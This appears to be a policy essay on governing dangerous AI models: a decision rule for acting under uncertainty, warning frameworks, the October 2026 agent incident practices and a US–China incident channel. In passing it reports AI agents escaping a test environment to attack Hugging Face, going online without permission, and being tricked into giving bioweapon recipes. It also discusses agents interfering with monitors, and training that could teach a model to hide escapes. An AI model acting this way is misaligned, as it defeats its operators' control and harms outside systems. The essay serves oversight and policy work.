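One drawback of export controls is that other countries react. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, with an exemption for US-based companies. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, which also cites reports that Trump had put off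 tougher limits. Chip controls are also slow, because they may hold back the next model a Chinese company trains but leave it with the one it already has.

### A rule for deciding when to act

A simple rule shows why the threshold should differ from one response to another. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *L* the loss if it is real and nobody acts, *r* the share of that loss that a response would prevent, and *C* the cost of the response. If the government does nothing, its expected loss is *pL*. If it acts, it pays *C* and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. Acting is therefore better when

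*p* > *C* / (*rL*).

Suppose *L* is $50 billion and *r* is 0.4, so that a response would save $20 billion if the danger were real. A response costing $1 billion is worth taking if the probability that the danger is real is above 5 percent, and one costing $10 billion only if it is above 50 percent. A response costing more than $20 billion would not be worth taking even if the danger were certain.

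If a hacking test led officials to estimate a 20 percent chance of serious danger, that would justify the $1 billion response but not the $10 billion one. They would not need to settle whether the model had crossed a threshold before acting.

The cheaper response usually prevents less. Suppose the possible loss is $50 billion. Early access for defenders costs $1 billion and would prevent a tenth of the loss, while a ban on release costs $10 billion and would prevent four tenths. Early access is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 20 percent. A ban would be worthwhile above 50 percent if the only alternative were doing nothing, but the government should compare it with early access. The ban costs $9 billion more and would prevent another $15 billion of loss, so it is the better choice only above 60 percent.

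The rule also treats the decision as final, although officials can often delay it to learn more. Suppose the probability is 30 percent, too low to justify the $10 billion response in the original example. A one-month hold on release would cost $1 billion and let testers determine for certain whether the danger is real. If they confirmed it, the government could take the $10 billion response and save $20 billion, a net gain of $10 billion. A 30 percent chance of that gain is worth $3 billion, three times the cost of the hold. A short, reversible restriction can therefore make sense when a permanent one doesn't, provided that the tests will settle the question and officials lift the hold if testers find no danger.

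Irreversible losses need extra weight. The rule treats a 1 percent chance of losing $5 trillion the same as a certain loss of $50 billion, although a country could recover from the smaller loss and might not recover from the larger one. Nobody can withdraw an engineered virus once it is spreading, while a company can usually recover from a month of lost sales. A government could allow for this by counting an irreversible loss as, say, twice its size, which would halve every threshold. How much extra weight to give is a political judgement.

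The formula also leaves out who bears the costs and losses. Suppose a developer would bear the full $1 billion cost of a safeguard but only a tenth of the $50 billion loss, with the public bearing the rest. If the developer considered only its own interests, it would wait until the probability reached 50 percent, even though acting at 5 percent would be in the country's interest. Officials can act too early because they don't bear the cost of a company's lost sales or its customers' disrupted work, as when the government's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

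These numbers are all hard to estimate for a new danger, and two honest officials could disagree about *p* by a factor of ten. The rule still helps them find out what they disagree about. One might think an attack unlikely, while the other thinks it likely but doubts that withholding the model would prevent it. More tests of the model would help them judge how likely an attack is, but not whether withholding the model would prevent it.

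### Agreeing on responses in advance

Officials who first discuss these estimates during a crisis will probably use whatever power is nearest. The IAPS playbook is an attempt to have the discussion earlier. Rosen and Covino wrote it after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while the White House was still considering how to respond. They recommend that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, develop an "indicators and warning framework" for AI. It would work in three stages:

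1. Intelligence analysts track foreign computing infrastructure, model capabilities, research, movements of skilled staff and official strategy on AI.
2. ODNI, working with the NIST testing centre and the National Cyber Director, chooses observable measures that would show a capability approaching a level of national security concern.
3. With the National Security Council, it ties those measures to responses agreed in advance, such as stronger export controls or more investment in automated defence.

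This would extend triggers to foreign models, which the executive order's voluntary process hardly reaches. But Rosen and Covino don't choose any measures or thresholds, and their two sample responses suit different situations. Automated defence would help at once against a Chinese model already as good at hacking as Mythos. Chip controls make more sense as a response to an earlier sign, such as a large new data centre.

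For emergencies, the playbook proposes a Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats, which would meet when an incident passed a defined level of severity. It could call on a reserve of outside experts who already had security clearances. This is sensible, because a biologist or a specialist in AI agents needs to be cleared before an emergency. The council would only assess threats and response plans, so a false alarm would do little harm, and the severity level for convening it could be fairly low.

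Rosen and Covino also want the NIST centre to negotiate tests of models that companies use internally. In their view, existing agreements seem designed for models intended for public release, so they may leave out the most powerful ones. Without such access, the government might have a response ready but be unable to tell when to use it. The Institute for Progress's if-then rule for automated research has the same weakness.

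Agreeing on a response in advance is risky because the indicator may be misleading. A rival could exaggerate its progress to provoke an expensive reaction, or analysts could mistake a cloud services data centre for one built to train a frontier model. Officials could reasonably let minor responses follow automatically and require a new decision for anything as serious as export controls.

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, make a broader case for preparing before anyone knows which response will be necessary. They are concerned with "transformative AI", meaning AI that could change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but much faster. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

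- Transformative AI might arrive within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
- Nobody knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
- It will eventually need some governance because of its importance for national security.
- Governments take a long time to build the institutions they would need.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, because if governments could build a competent regulator in a few weeks, they could wait for better evidence. Winter and Bullock think that by the time the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. Their view has some support from the summer of 2026, when officials worried about Anthropic's models used export controls, which were designed for other purposes.

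Winter and Bullock reject leaving the matter to the market, because companies under pressure to move quickly may spend too little on safety and don't bear all the harm they cause. They also object to the precautionary principle, which Bengio and Martin rely on, because someone deeply uncertain about the risks can't use it to decide what to regulate. Winter and Bullock want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, share findings with close allies, build testing capacity and publish voluntary security standards. They also want legal definitions that officials can update faster than a statute.

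Under the decision rule, preparation helps by making a later response cheaper or more effective. Suppose that spending $200 million on testers and legal powers would let a later response prevent 50 percent of a $50 billion loss instead of 40 percent. The improvement would save $5 billion if the danger were real, so the preparation is worthwhile if the probability of the danger being real is above 4 percent. Winter and Bullock claim that virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds even marginally will be worth the cost, which is too strong because a government has limited money and skilled staff, and a useless programme may take both from a useful one.

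They also say that their measures would burden companies only negligibly. This is plausible for whistleblower protection and voluntary standards, but less so for mandatory testing, which they include in the capacity governments should build. Emergency powers can also be abused. Congress could reduce that risk by attaching time limits and court review when it creates the powers, since it will have less leverage once an emergency has begun.

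### How much time a restriction buys

Even a well-prepared government can restrict only the models it can reach. Epoch AI and the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. If the United States keeps a dangerous model from the public, attackers may therefore be able to download a similar one less than a year later. The restriction may lengthen the lag a little, though not reliably, by making it harder for competitors to learn from the model's answers.

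Officials also have less time than the full lag. If they take two months after a model's release to confirm the danger and restrict it, they have two to five months left before a comparable open-weight model arrives. They can prevent some attacks during that time, but the lasting benefit comes from fixing software flaws. If software makers knew of 1,000 serious flaws and fixed a fifth of the remaining ones each month, about 410 would be left after four months and 210 after seven. If they fixed a twentieth each month, about 810 would be left after four months and 700 after seven.

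The decision rule shows how much those repairs matter. Suppose attackers with such a model would cause $50 billion of harm, spread evenly over two years, and a restriction would delay them by four to seven months. Without any repairs, the restriction would prevent between 17 and 29 percent of the harm. If it cost $5 billion, it would be worthwhile only if the danger were at least 60 percent likely with a four-month delay, or 34 percent likely with a seven-month delay. If repairs during the delay also halved the harm that came afterwards, the threshold would fall to between 15 and 17 percent, so repairs would strengthen the case for a four-month restriction more than three extra months of delay would.

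Restricting a dangerous model gives more protection when the threat is to software, because software makers can send a repair to millions of computers, although some owners won't install it in time and better models will find flaws that earlier ones missed. Biology has no equivalent of a software update. A few months might be enough to tighten screening of synthetic DNA orders but not to build much new vaccine capacity, so restricting a biologically dangerous model gives less protection unless that work is already under way.

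Foreign models set a similar limit. Rosen and Covino put China's AI industry about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reports that some insiders think Chinese AI isn't yet sophisticated enough to cause alarm about loss of control, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says some Chinese models can already "cause some real trouble". US security companies have reported that Kimi models, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got online when they shouldn't have or could be tricked into giving recipes for biological weapons. Those companies sell protection against such dangers, so their reports need independent checks.

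The US government can't order a Chinese developer to withhold a model. Khaleej Times reports that some Chinese companies are deliberately reducing their models' hacking abilities, but Washington can't rely on all of them to do that. The government can still test a foreign open-weight model after release, warn American defenders and help them fix vulnerabilities. Restricting an American model still makes sense if it is the only one of its kind and defenders use the delay, but it makes much less sense once anyone can download a similar model.

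### The October 2026 incident practices

Notification is the least burdensome response, and the US government now has a common description of how it should work. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The practices carry out part of the 2025 AI Action Plan. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 NIST workshop, quotes the plan's aim of minimizing disruption to critical services if AI systems fail.

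The practices introduce two terms, which the National Law Review describes in detail. A "control incident" occurs when an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures. A "near-miss" is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system. The episode in which OpenAI's models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face fits the definition of a control incident.

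The agencies' definition excludes some serious events. If an attacker hides an instruction in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed. They treat the actions of an agent built with a secret backdoor the same way. A criminal's use of a model to attack a hospital isn't a control incident either, because the model did what its user wanted. The definition therefore suits loss of control, but a government would need other reports to learn about misuse.

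The ten practices fall into five stages:

- **Prepare.** Companies give each agent only the access it needs, assess the risk before each run or set of runs, and expect agents to find mistakes in their security.
- **Detect.** They monitor the agent, its harness and the network, and keep the agent from interfering with the monitors.
- **Respond.** They automatically shut down the affected activity, pause similar agents and preserve the evidence, including actions that the system blocked.
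- **Recover.** They rebuild from a trusted version and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
- **Report.** They notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, meet their legal duties, and then voluntarily share details with the NIST centre and the NSA.

For the recovery stage, the agencies advise companies to choose methods that neither reinforce the escape behaviour nor hide it. If a company penalises a model for every escape that the monitors catch, it may train the model to avoid detection.

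Events trigger these practices, so a company can follow them without deciding whether its model has reached any capability threshold. Pausing a few agents for a day disrupts little, and a near-miss is enough to justify it. But each company judges how severe an incident was, and the final step is voluntary. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), another set of slides from the May workshop, separates the continuous exchange of lessons from formal notification to a designated authority. The final step is part of the exchange of lessons, so officials can't treat a company's silence as evidence that nothing has happened.

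In early December 2026, no federal law required companies to follow the practices, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which could give them some force in lawsuits and contracts. NIST has said that later work may address training and evaluation of agentic AI, according to ExecutiveGov.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

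An American AI agent that broke into a Chinese power company's network could cause a crisis even if nobody had ordered the break-in. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. In September 2026, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, and China writes "AI". Neither quoted passage defines an incident.

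Specialists have suggested different thresholds. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources is a likely reason to notify the other country. Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

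These suggestions could work together if the response depended on the severity of the incident. Technical staff could exchange messages about minor intrusions, senior officials could handle a hospital shutdown, and the presidents could speak about nuclear systems. If the channel carried only news of serious harm, the two countries might miss the chance to prevent a misunderstanding early with a short message. If it carried reports of every stray agent, staff might stop paying attention, and each side would reveal a lot about its own companies' weaknesses.

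Triolo also points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. The October practices don't impose that duty on American companies. Chan told the AFP news agency that laboratories in China are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". A government can't send a prompt warning about an incident that its companies have kept from it. Identifying the source of an incident can take time, as it did with the Hugging Face attack, so the channel should also let the victim ask whether the other country recognises the agent.

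A country hit by a cyberattack might doubt even a prompt message blaming a runaway agent, and want evidence, because a government that had ordered the attack could make the same claim. The October practices encourage companies to keep tamper-resistant records and to share timelines and transcripts with the people an incident affects. Such records could help distinguish an accident from an attack, but a security agency would hesitate to give a rival any that exposed how a frontier model worked. The two sides could agree in advance on a limited set of evidence to share.

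Economic officials have been in charge so far. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the September dialogue, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and preparations for the next round went through the two countries' trade consultations. This arrangement gives the dialogue access to both leaders, but it may work poorly in a cyber emergency at night. Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own country's models is involved in a serious incident. As of 17 November, public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

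Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding therefore sets no threshold that either country could accuse the other of crossing.

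UDN reported that the next dialogue would take place on 27 November. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) likewise proposed that they discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which would move the talks from responding to incidents towards preventing them. In early December, the channel still appeared to have no published definition of an incident and no published threshold for sending an alert. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.
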